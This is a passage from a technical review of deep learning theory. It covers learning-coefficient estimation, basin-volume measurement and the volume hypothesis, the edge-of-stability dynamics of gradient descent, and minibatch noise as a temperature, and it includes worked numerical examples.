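Under this code, more data can justify a more complex solution. In natural-logarithm units, the leading terms of the message length for a solution with loss $L$ and coefficient $\lambda$ are $nL+\lambda\ln n$. If one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's but its coefficient is 50 lower, it gives the shorter message up to about 54,500 examples. Beyond that, the solution with the higher coefficient does.

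The theorem requires that some setting of the weights produces exactly the true distribution and that the examples are independent. Neither holds for a language model that predicts text token by token. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each block of text as one example, which is reasonable when training uses shuffled blocks, but they note that this doesn't cover later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They also assume finitely many possible outcomes, each with at least some fixed probability. They regard the finiteness assumption as a convenience that one could drop. Even when all the assumptions hold, the bounded term can be large for a big network, and the theorem doesn't give the number of examples needed before $\lambda\log n$ dominates.

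The code gives short names to functions that fill a lot of weight space in one particular architecture, and these need not be simple functions. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

Here $f_1$ is a simple rule that returns its input, and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=0$ the squared error against the table grows like $w^{16}$, so the table's learning coefficient is $\tfrac1{16}$. The rule, at $w=1$, has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$. If the two functions have an average squared difference of 1, then 56 percent of the range of $w$ matches the table to within a squared error of 0.0001, and 0.13 percent matches the rule. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a parameter that blends two ready-made functions. They leave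 open whether low coefficients in real networks correspond to functions that are simple in some wider sense.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the basin volume of a large network directly at many tolerances. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\ln n}$$

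where $L_n$ is the training loss and $\gamma$ controls how closely the draws stay near $w^*$. Their estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big)$$

This works because the draws have an average excess loss of $\lambda/(n\beta)$ if the volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$ and $\gamma$ has little influence. For the loss $x^2$, the formula gives the correct value, $\lambda = \tfrac12$. The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes small gradient steps on batches of examples and adds random noise to each step.

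The estimates came close to the theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. These networks multiply their input by a series of matrices and have no ReLUs or other nonlinear units. For other networks, there is usually no known value to compare with. If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, it doesn't spread through the basin, and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the run breaks down. A large $\gamma$ hides the shape of the loss. The estimate can even be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than $w^*$, and Lau and colleagues removed such runs by hand in their tests on image classifiers. They also haven't proved that the version with $\gamma$ converges to the true local coefficient. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that samplers that adapt the step size to each weight gave the best estimates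 on deep linear networks.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether language models with a higher estimated coefficient are harder to compress. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. For each model, they took snapshots between training steps 2,000 and 90,000.

Their main test was quantization, in which they rounded every weight to one of $n_q$ evenly spaced values. They looked for the smallest $n_q$ that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This is a large tolerance: with natural logarithms, it multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.61. To connect rounding with the learning coefficient, they compare the volume of one grid cell with the basin volume, which suggests that each weight needs about

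$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon\ \text{bits}$$

They present this argument as informal, since a cell can have the same volume as the basin without fitting inside it. For two weights with the loss $x^2$ and a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula gives 3.3 bits per weight. But if both weights use the same grid, each needs 6.6 bits, because the spacing has to suit the more sensitive weight. An ordinary grid therefore can't use all the flatness that the learning coefficient measures.

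Even so, the required precision increased linearly with the estimated coefficient over much of training, and the linear fits explained at least 98 percent of the variation. Urdshals and colleagues left some snapshots out of these fits. The fits were worse when the grid had to span the largest weight than when its range was chosen to keep the loss low. The paper reports the linear relation for the number of levels $n_q$ in one place and for bits in another. Only the relation for bits follows from the argument, although the two can look alike over a narrow range.

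The other ways of damaging the models gave weaker results:

| Method | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| Factorization: replacing weight matrices by products of smaller ones | Compressibility mostly falls as the coefficient rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance mostly falls as the coefficient rises |
| Equal noise for all weights | No consistent relation |
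| Deleting attention heads and retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

The strong correlation for quantization may also arise simply because both the estimated coefficient and the required precision generally increase during training. Plotting the precision against the training step gives similar curves. A sharper test would compare models with the same amount of training but different coefficients.

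The estimates are also implausibly small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5, the formula would then give the largest model about a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, and no rounded network works with so few bits. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic. They also had to replace the theoretically justified $\beta$ because it made the sampling unstable, and the estimates depend on which $\beta$ is used. They therefore compare only snapshots of the same model under the same settings.

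### The volume hypothesis

Basin volume may also affect which solution training finds. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among networks with low training loss, those that generalize well fill far more of weight space than those that don't. An optimizer would then usually find a network that generalizes well, even with no bias toward such networks.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate the two influences. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions with low training loss, and let $\mu$ be the probability that a randomly initialized network already lies in a region. Then

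$$\ln\frac{P(\text{training ends in }A)}{P(\text{training ends in }B)}=\ln\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}+\ln\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the factor by which training raises the probability of a region. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the last term is zero whenever the training losses are equal. Scherlis and Belrose think this is false for real networks, partly because gradient descent concentrates the weights along steep directions much faster than along shallow ones. They find it more plausible that the volume term is merely the larger of the two.

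A large volume in this sense also gives a short description. A sender and receiver can generate the same list of random networks from a shared seed, and the sender gives the position of the first one that fits the training data. If a random network fits with probability $p$, this takes roughly $\log_2(1/p)$ bits on average. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the equivalent argument for test error, in which $1/p$ replaces the number of candidate networks. The relevant quantity is the total volume of all fitting networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that each minimum that training finds can be fairly small if there are many of them, so flatter minima may exist that training rarely reaches.

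### Measuring basins along random directions

Huang, Emam and colleagues estimated basin volumes in 2020 by starting at the trained weights, choosing a random direction $u$ and moving along it until the loss reached a cutoff. If the distance is $r(u)$ and the network has $d$ weights, the volume is a known constant times the average of

$$r(u)^d$$

over all directions. The formula is exact if every straight line from the trained weights leaves the region only once. In practice, however, a finite sample gives a value that is far too low, because the average depends mostly on extremely rare directions.

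Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid with 1,000 perpendicular axes, half of them with a half-width of 1 and half with 0.1. Nearly every random direction has a component along the narrow axes, so the typical distance from the center to the edge is 0.14. A sphere with the same volume as the basin would have a radius of 0.32. Because volume scales with the thousandth power of the radius, a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about $10^{350}$. A large overestimate is very unlikely, since the chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. The estimate is therefore effectively a lower limit.

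Scherlis and Belrose changed the method in three ways. First, they sample flat directions more often and correct the average for the uneven sampling. To find these directions in large networks, they use the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common variant of SGD, keeps during training. Second, they weight each part of the region by its probability under the initialization distribution. Without this weighting, a single direction that never affects the output would make the volume infinite. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Third, they set the edge of the region where the network's predictions reach a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from those of the trained network. This measures how much the network's behavior changes and doesn't require labeled data.

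Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for a Pythia model with 31 million weights. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which is more than storing each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number takes. Part of this large bit count may be real, because training can move weights to values that are very unlikely at initialization. The rest would come from the estimator's tendency to understate volume. They say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

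They also compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to give wrong answers on a separate set of images while still fitting the ordinary training data. Huang and Emam's group had found that poisoned networks had smaller basins, and the same was eventually true of this classifier, which has 3.4 million weights. The poisoned version had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the normal one's at around step 30,000, when its losses on ordinary test images and on the poison set diverged. The coding argument predicts a smaller volume for the poisoned version because its weights had to hold extra information about the poison set. The comparison doesn't show that volume can rank networks that haven't been poisoned.

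The volume estimates appear to conflict with the learning-coefficient estimates. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, the volume of the Pythia model scaled as if $\lambda$ were $d/2$, or about 15 million, while Urdshals and colleagues' estimates are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of the loss, or from the initialization distribution, which limits how much the flat directions can contribute. Their estimator alone could also produce this result. If the KL divergence rises quadratically along every sampled line, the distance $r$ to the cutoff grows as the square root of the cutoff, so $r^d$ grows as the cutoff to the power $d/2$, however many flat directions the network has. For example, with two parameters $x$ and $y$ and the loss $x^2$, almost every random line gives an exponent of 1 at small cutoffs, although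 the true value is $\tfrac12$.

### Sampling networks without gradient descent

A more direct test of the volume hypothesis is to choose networks at random from those that fit the training data. In 2024 Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network made no training errors. The networks they found generalized worse than those trained with SGD, but the search is so slow that they could use at most 32 examples. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) used a sampling method from physics on larger datasets and mostly supported the hypothesis.

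Pakman and colleagues looked at dataset sizes in between. Their networks have 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. A random walk flips a few weights at a time while estimating how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It avoids combinations it has already found to be common, so that it also reaches rare ones, such as networks without training errors. A single run could take nearly four weeks. For the smallest architecture, the test accuracies in percent were:

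| Training examples | 30 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, typical random network without training errors | 28.5 | 66.6 | 75.0 |
| MNIST, gradient descent | 58.7 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| FashionMNIST, typical random network without training errors | 31.7 | 62.1 | 67.3 |
| FashionMNIST, gradient descent | 58.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 |

The accuracy gap shrank with more data in most of their comparisons, which they take as an explanation for the earlier disagreement. But it shrank partly because both accuracies approached 100 percent. On MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient training remained ahead in every setting, so volume alone doesn't account for its test accuracy at these sizes. SGD noise doesn't explain the advantage either, since full-batch training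 had a higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of 18 settings.

Whether the volume hypothesis holds may also depend on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

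## How the step size limits sharpness

The networks that Pakman and colleagues trained did better than typical random ones even when every step used the whole training set, so gradient descent must favor some solutions without SGD noise. One reason is that when a valley is too steep for the step size, gradient descent jumps from one wall to the other and climbs out.

### Steps on a parabola

Take a single weight with the loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, which has its minimum at zero. The slope at $w$ is $hw$, so one step of gradient descent gives

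$$w \leftarrow w-\eta hw=(1-\eta h)\,w$$

Each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means

$$h<\frac{2}{\eta}$$

With a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. Starting from an error of 1, gradient descent then behaves as follows:

| Curvature $h$ | Factor per step | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
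|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

At a curvature of 190, each step overshoots the minimum but leaves the weight a little closer to it. At 210, each step leaves the weight a little farther away, so the error grows exponentially.

With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above $2/\eta$ is enough to make gradient descent unstable. Gradient descent cannot settle at such a minimum unless it lands exactly on it. In the two-weight ReLU network from the section on rescaling, the threshold is 40 for a step size of 0.05. This rules out the minimum at $(10,0.1)$, where the top eigenvalue is 100.01, but not the one at $(1,1)$, where it is 2.

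### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the top eigenvalue usually does not stay below the threshold throughout training, although this calculation suggests that training works only if it does. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, using all the images at every step. With a step size of 2/600, the top eigenvalue rose almost continuously until the network reached 99 percent training accuracy, without reaching the threshold of 600. They call this rise *progressive sharpening*.

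They then trained the same network with a step size of 0.01. The top eigenvalue rose to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, as they would on a parabola. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. But training didn't diverge. The top eigenvalue stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling in the long run despite short-term ups and downs. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*. They observed it in eleven kinds of network trained on the same images and in a transformer trained on text.

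In another run, they lowered the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The top eigenvalue immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new threshold, so the larger step size had been keeping it from rising.

Avoiding the edge would make training very slow. For one standard image classifier, Cohen and colleagues followed the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The top eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying stable along that path would require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 steps that training took with a step size of 0.16.

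Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the usual classification loss, the top eigenvalue typically drops at the end of training, because this loss has little curvature once the network is confident. With small batches, the top eigenvalue doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps still keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues say they do not claim any connection between the top eigenvalue and generalization.

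### Why the swings reduce the curvature

On a parabola, nothing would stop the swings from growing. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why they stop in a neural network. Suppose the weights alternate between two points at a distance $x$ on either side of a center $\bar w$, along the most curved direction. If the top eigenvalue at the center is $h_1(\bar w)$, the average loss at the two points is about

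$$L(\bar w)+\tfrac12x^2\,h_1(\bar w)$$

Over two steps, gradient descent moves the center roughly down the slope of this whole expression. The center therefore moves toward lower loss and toward wider parts of the valley, and the pull toward wider parts gets stronger as the swings grow. That pull comes from the third derivative of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. A parabola doesn't produce it because its curvature is the same everywhere.

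Let $y$ be the amount by which the top eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two equations:

$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right)$$

The number $\alpha$ says how strongly ordinary descent raises the top eigenvalue, and $\beta$ says how strongly the swings lower it. With a step size of 0.01, $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=200{,}000$, the cycle looks like this:

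1. While the swings are tiny, the top eigenvalue rises by 0.1 per step.
2. Once it passes 200, the swings grow. At 205, they grow by 5 percent per step.
3. When the swings exceed 0.01, the top eigenvalue begins to fall. At a swing of 0.02, it falls by 0.3 per step.
4. Below 200, the swings shrink again, and the cycle starts over.

A swing of size $x$ adds about $x^2/\eta$ to the loss. With $\eta = 0.01$, that is 0.01 for a swing of 0.01 and 0.04 for a swing of 0.02. The loss therefore spikes as the swings grow and recovers as they shrink, while the weights keep moving downhill in all the other directions. Gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping the top eigenvalue at or below $2/\eta$.

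Damian and colleagues tested an extended version of these equations on two image classifiers and a small transformer. It closely tracked the loss, the top eigenvalue and the distance from the constrained path. The theory covers only one unstable direction at a time. In practice, more eigenvalues reach the threshold one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic. The theory also assumes progressive sharpening (a positive $\alpha$) without explaining it.

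Because the exact path is so hard to follow, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe only its running average. They call the smooth curve that this average follows a *central flow*. With one unstable direction, the swings settle at $x^2=2\alpha/\beta$, and putting this value into the expression above gives an average movement per step of

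$$-\eta\left(\nabla L+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\nabla h_1\right)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient. The second term cancels exactly the part of the downhill step that would have raised the top eigenvalue. The measured loss is then the sum of the loss along the central flow, which falls steadily, and the extra loss from the swings. Cohen and Damian's group derived these flows informally, but the flows predicted long training runs accurately for several kinds of network. All of these predictions are for training on the full dataset at every step.

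### Why the curvature rises to the threshold

Self-stabilization explains what happens once the top eigenvalue reaches $2/\eta$, but not why it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approaches this by adding up the changes in the loss. If $d_k$ is the $k$-th step and $r_k$ is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by exactly

$$L(w_{k+1})-L(w_k)=-\tfrac12\|d_k\|^2\left(\frac2\eta-r_k\right)$$

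The loss therefore falls when $r_k$ is below $2/\eta$ and rises when it is above. Adding up all the steps of a run and dividing by the total squared step length gives

$$\text{average of } r_k=\frac2\eta-\frac{2\times\text{total fall in loss}}{\sum_k\|d_k\|^2}$$

where longer steps count for more in the average. The loss can't fall forever, so if the sum of squared steps keeps growing, the average curvature has to approach $2/\eta$. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the loss falls by 2 in total. If the squared steps add up to 0.1, the average curvature is 160. If they add up to 1, it is 196.

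But a run that goes smoothly downhill and stops has a much smaller sum. In this example it would be about 0.02, which puts the average curvature near zero in the formula. Litman's result shows that a run that keeps bouncing must have curvature near the threshold, but the curvature first has to rise enough for the bouncing to start.

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied this earlier stage by training networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers (rules for turning gradients into steps), always from the same starting weights. Most of these optimizers use *momentum*, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. With a fraction of 0.9, each gradient is eventually applied $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ times, so Lee and Lee multiply the step size by 10 to get an effective step size.

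When plotted against the effective step size, the top eigenvalue followed nearly the same curve for all ten optimizers until each reached its own edge of stability. The shape of this curve differed between architectures. How much the curvature rises before the edge therefore seems to depend on the network and the effective step size, not on the type of momentum.

The common curve has three parts. With very small steps, the top eigenvalue ended below its starting value. With medium steps it ended higher, and with large steps it was inversely proportional to the step size. These parts may partly be stages of the same training path. Every run had 200,000 steps, which at the smallest step size of $10^{-7}$ add up to about two steps of 0.01, so that run ended when training had barely begun. Progressive sharpening still has no accepted theoretical explanation, according to Cohen and Damian's group.

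### How optimizers change the limit

Momentum raises the threshold, but the mechanism is the same. The most common form adds a fraction $\beta_1$ of the previous step to each new step, which makes the threshold $(2+2\beta_1)/\eta$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01 and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the threshold is 380.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam change more than the number. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so every weight has its own step size. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, measured the *preconditioned* curvature, meaning the curvature after the same division. In full-batch training with Adam at its usual momentum of 0.9, the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian settled near $38/\eta$. (The threshold is ten times $3.8/\eta$ because Adam averages the recent gradients instead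 of adding them up.)

The ordinary top eigenvalue usually kept rising. If the curvature along a weight and its recent gradients both grow tenfold, the ratio between them stays the same and Adam remains stable. When Cohen and Ghorbani's group fixed the divisors at their values from the middle of a run, the ordinary top eigenvalue mostly stopped growing at the edge. Adam can therefore enter steep regions because it keeps adjusting the divisors. The group also cites an earlier experiment in which an adaptive optimizer reached a solution with 40 times the top eigenvalue that SGD reached. For networks trained with Adam, the step size doesn't put a fixed limit on ordinary curvature. It may still influence that curvature, since the central flows of adaptive optimizers also drift toward regions of lower curvature, where they can take larger steps.

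Even for plain gradient descent, the limit is less exact than the early experiments suggested. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimizers and divided the measured top eigenvalue by the predicted threshold. For plain gradient descent, the typical ratio rose from 0.90 at the smallest of five step sizes to 1.62 at the largest. The ratio was 0.96 for Adam and reached 21 for AdaGrad, which divides its steps by the accumulated size of all past gradients.

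Their explanation is that the steps don't always point in the most curved direction. When they used the curvature along the actual step instead, the typical ratio never went much above 1 for any optimizer. For plain gradient descent, this ratio is Litman's $r_k$ divided by $2/\eta$, and his formula already implies that it averages close to 1 in a long run that keeps bouncing. Stability therefore limits the curvature along the optimizer's steps, and the top eigenvalue can be considerably higher.

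### Which examples the limit affects

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested what staying at the edge does to different training examples. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks with 10,000 images, among which they tracked four groups of 50:

- typical images of their class
- images near the boundary between the classes
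- outliers, which they made by shifting typical images far away from the other class
- typical images with the wrong label

When the top eigenvalue reached the threshold, they split the run into two copies. One continued with a step size of 0.01. The other used 0.005, which doubled its threshold, so its top eigenvalue was below the threshold until it rose to the new value. They compared the copies after equal amounts of training, measured as step size times number of steps.

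The copy at the edge reduced its loss faster on the outliers and the mislabeled images, and more slowly on the typical and boundary images. Loss on the outliers fell faster because their gradients lined up with the most curved direction. As a control, Kwag and colleagues shifted each outlier by the same distance but in a random direction, after which the gradients no longer lined up and most of the effect disappeared. With the usual classification loss, only the mislabeled images showed the faster drop, because the network soon became confident about the outliers and their gradients shrank.

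This fits poorly with the idea that a limit on curvature favors simple solutions. The network learned wrong labels on typical images faster at the edge, even though such labels are exceptions that a general rule cannot predict. However, the experiment measured how fast the network learned, not how many bits it takes to describe the final network. The outliers were also artificial, with some pixel values outside the normal range, and the effect got weaker with more classes.

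### How many bits the limit saves

By the formula $\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2(nh_i)$, halving one eigenvalue saves half a bit. The image classifier's top eigenvalue peaked at 2,227.6 with tiny steps, and a step size of 0.16 puts the threshold at 12.5. Lowering one eigenvalue from 2,227.6 to 12.5 saves 3.7 bits. Encoding the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 without a network takes about 166,000 bits. To save a tenth of that, the step size limit would have to lower about 4,400 eigenvalues by the same factor.

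Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the next few eigenvalues also level off near the threshold, but limiting sharpness in a few directions saves only a few dozen bits. If the eigenvalues in 4,400 directions had leveled off at 12.5, they alone would contribute 55,000 to the trace, so measuring the trace at the end of training is one way to check whether the limit affects that many.

Increased curvature in other directions could also cancel the saving. If the top eigenvalue falls from 400 to 200 while the eigenvalues of ten nearly flat directions each rise from 0.01 to 0.02, the first change saves half a bit and the others add five bits in total. The mechanism acts on the steepest directions, so it doesn't prevent this.

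Lower curvature may also reflect only a different scaling of the same function. Gan (*Product-Stability*, 2026) studies networks whose output is the product of two weights. He proves that, for a broad class of losses, gradient descent that starts slightly above the threshold ends at a minimum with a top eigenvalue just below $2/\eta$. At every minimum of such a network, the top eigenvalue equals the trace, so the limit applies to all of the curvature. But the minima all have the same product, so they compute the same function. The swings lower the curvature only by making the two weights more equal in size.

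With the squared error used earlier, moving from $(20,0.05)$ to $(14.1,0.071)$ halves the top eigenvalue from 400 to 200. The move is a rescaling, so it doesn't change the shortest description of the function.

Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, connect the threshold to a posterior over weights. They train a bell curve over the weights instead of a single setting and estimate its average loss from $M$ random draws at each step. The noise in this estimate lowers the threshold to roughly

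$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+1/M}$$

With one draw per step, the threshold is half as high, which again saves half a bit for each direction it affects. They derived this factor for linear regression, assuming the signal and the noise in the gradient are equally strong, and it held approximately for a small neural network. Their posterior resembles the one in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, but they leave out the KL divergence, so training doesn't directly reward a shorter message.

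The step size would shorten descriptions appreciably only if it made thousands of directions flatter without making others steeper, and did so by more than rescaling. This could happen because a limit on the top eigenvalue may send training into a different region of weight space, where all the eigenvalues are smaller. One could test this by training networks with different step sizes to the same loss and comparing their basin volumes, or the sums of the logarithms of their curvatures, after removing differences in scale.

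The flattening would also have to last until the end of training. Many training recipes reduce the step size over time, which raises the threshold. When Cohen and Kaur's group reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the top eigenvalue rose from about 200 to 300, which adds 0.3 bits for that direction. A tenfold reduction could add up to 1.7 bits for each direction at the threshold, if training continued long enough for the curvature to reach the new threshold.

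## How minibatch noise selects among minima

The step size limits curvature even when every step uses the whole training set. But most training uses small random batches, and the recent debate about flat minima began with experiments on batch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. They ran each setup five times with Adam until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in a small box around the final weights, where each weight $w$ could move by up to $0.001(|w|+1)$. They reported the increase over the loss at the final weights as a percentage of one plus that loss.

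| | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 / 97.8 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0 / 59.5 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 / 77.3 | 29 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 / 87.3 | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 / 46.5 | 30 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 / 57.8 | 13 / 422 |

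The large-batch networks did worse on new data even though they fit the training data nearly as well, with training accuracy above 98 percent in every case. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp valleys, and that large batches have too little noise to do this.

The table supports a link between batch size and sharpness better than one between sharpness and test error. On MNIST, the large batch made the network about 170 times sharper and reduced its accuracy by 0.2 points. For the shallow network on CIFAR-100, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Keskar and colleagues also tried remedies such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to relatively sharp minima.

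Much of the gap came from the training recipe. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, compared batches of 128 and 4,096. For a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, the larger batch reduced accuracy from 92.8 to 86.1 percent. They recovered the loss in three stages:

1. Multiplying the step size by the square root of 32, the ratio of the batch sizes, gave 89.3 percent.
2. Computing batch normalization (which standardizes the inputs to each unit over a batch) on groups of 128 examples gave 90.5 percent.
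3. Training for as many steps as with small batches, which meant 32 times as many passes through the data, gave 93.1 percent.

With all three changes, large batches did better than small ones in five of six networks and were 0.1 points behind in the sixth. This doesn't show that noise is irrelevant, because Hoffer and colleagues chose the larger step size to keep the random part of each step as strong as before. Smith, Elsen and De (*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2020) later found that very large batches could still do substantially worse than small ones after careful tuning, even with the same number of steps and a lower training loss.

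### Where the noise is strongest

When a batch of $B$ examples is much smaller than the training set, the variance of SGD noise in any direction is $1/B$ times the variance of single-example gradients in that direction. The *gradient covariance* $C$ is the matrix that gives the single-example variance in every direction.

Linear regression with one weight shows why this noise is usually stronger in more curved directions. If the network predicts $wx_i$ and its error is $r_i=wx_i-y_i$, half the squared error has the slope $x_ir_i$ on example $i$, and the curvature $h$ of the whole loss is the average of $x_i^2$. Large inputs therefore raise both the curvature and the slopes. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the inputs, the variance of the slopes near the minimum is about

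$$h\times\text{average of } r_i^2 = 2hL$$

The noise is proportional to the curvature and to the loss, and is zero when the network fits every example exactly. With the usual classification loss, $C$ equals the Hessian when the network predicts the true probabilities and there are enough examples.

### Noise as a temperature

The oldest account ignores this pattern and treats the noise as equally strong everywhere, with variance $\sigma^2$ for a single example. On a parabola with curvature $h$, one step of SGD is

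$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta h)\,w-\eta\xi$$

where the random error $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2/B$. The steps toward the minimum and the random kicks balance when the weight has a variance $v$ that satisfies $v=(1-\eta h)^2v+\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. The solution is

$$v=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{Bh\,(2-\eta h)}\approx\frac{T}{h},\qquad T=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}$$

if $\eta h$ is small. Physicists describe a particle in a heated landscape in the same way. Its probability of being at $w$ is proportional to $e^{-L(w)/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature, and this formula applies to the whole loss curve, including several valleys. (The factor of 2 in $T$ matters. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, define the temperature without it and print an exponent that is a quarter of the one their own equation of motion implies.)

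The probability of being somewhere in a valley is the area under this curve, which is proportional to $e^{-L/T}/\sqrt h$, with $L$ as the loss at the bottom. For two valleys $A$ and $B$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sqrt{\frac{h_B}{h_A}}\;e^{(L_B-L_A)/T}$$

Suppose the flat valley $A$ has curvature 1 and the sharp valley $B$ has curvature 100. At equal loss, $A$ is ten times as likely as $B$. If $B$ is deeper by 0.01, the odds are about 2,200 to 1 in favor of $B$ at $T=0.001$, but 3.7 to 1 in favor of $A$ at $T=0.01$. Making the batch a tenth as large raises the temperature by this amount.

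With many weights, the square root becomes a product of square roots, one for each direction. At equal loss, the base-2 logarithm of the odds is exactly the difference in description length given by $\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2(nh_i)$. If the temperature is $1/n$, the logarithm of the odds is the difference in total message length, including the corrections. So in this idealized setting, SGD would favor short descriptions directly.

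*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) proposed that SGD works in roughly this way. It argued that too little noise leaves the weights in deep but narrow minima, while too much keeps them from fitting the data, so some intermediate batch size should be best. Since the temperature depends on $\eta/B$, the best batch size should grow in proportion to the step size. Setting $T=1/n$ gives $B=\tfrac12\eta\sigma^2n$, so the best batch size should also grow with the size of the training set. In a network with 800 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the step size over two orders of magnitude, and to the number of training images once there were at least 20,000. But the accuracy gap between small and full batches shrank considerably when Smith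 and Le penalized large weights, so noise may partly have made up for missing regularization.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the ratio $\eta/B$ directly. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same ratio, one with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 128 and the other with 0.005 and 640, had nearly the same learning curve. In four-layer networks trained on pictures of clothing, a higher ratio correlated with a lower top eigenvalue and better accuracy on held-out images.

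Those four-layer networks used batch normalization, so some of the measured flattening may be due to a change in the scale of the weights. Scaling up the weights of a normalized layer leaves the function unchanged but lowers the curvature, as with weight normalization. Large and noisy steps tend to increase the length of the weight vector because the gradient is perpendicular to it.

### Why the temperature is only an analogy

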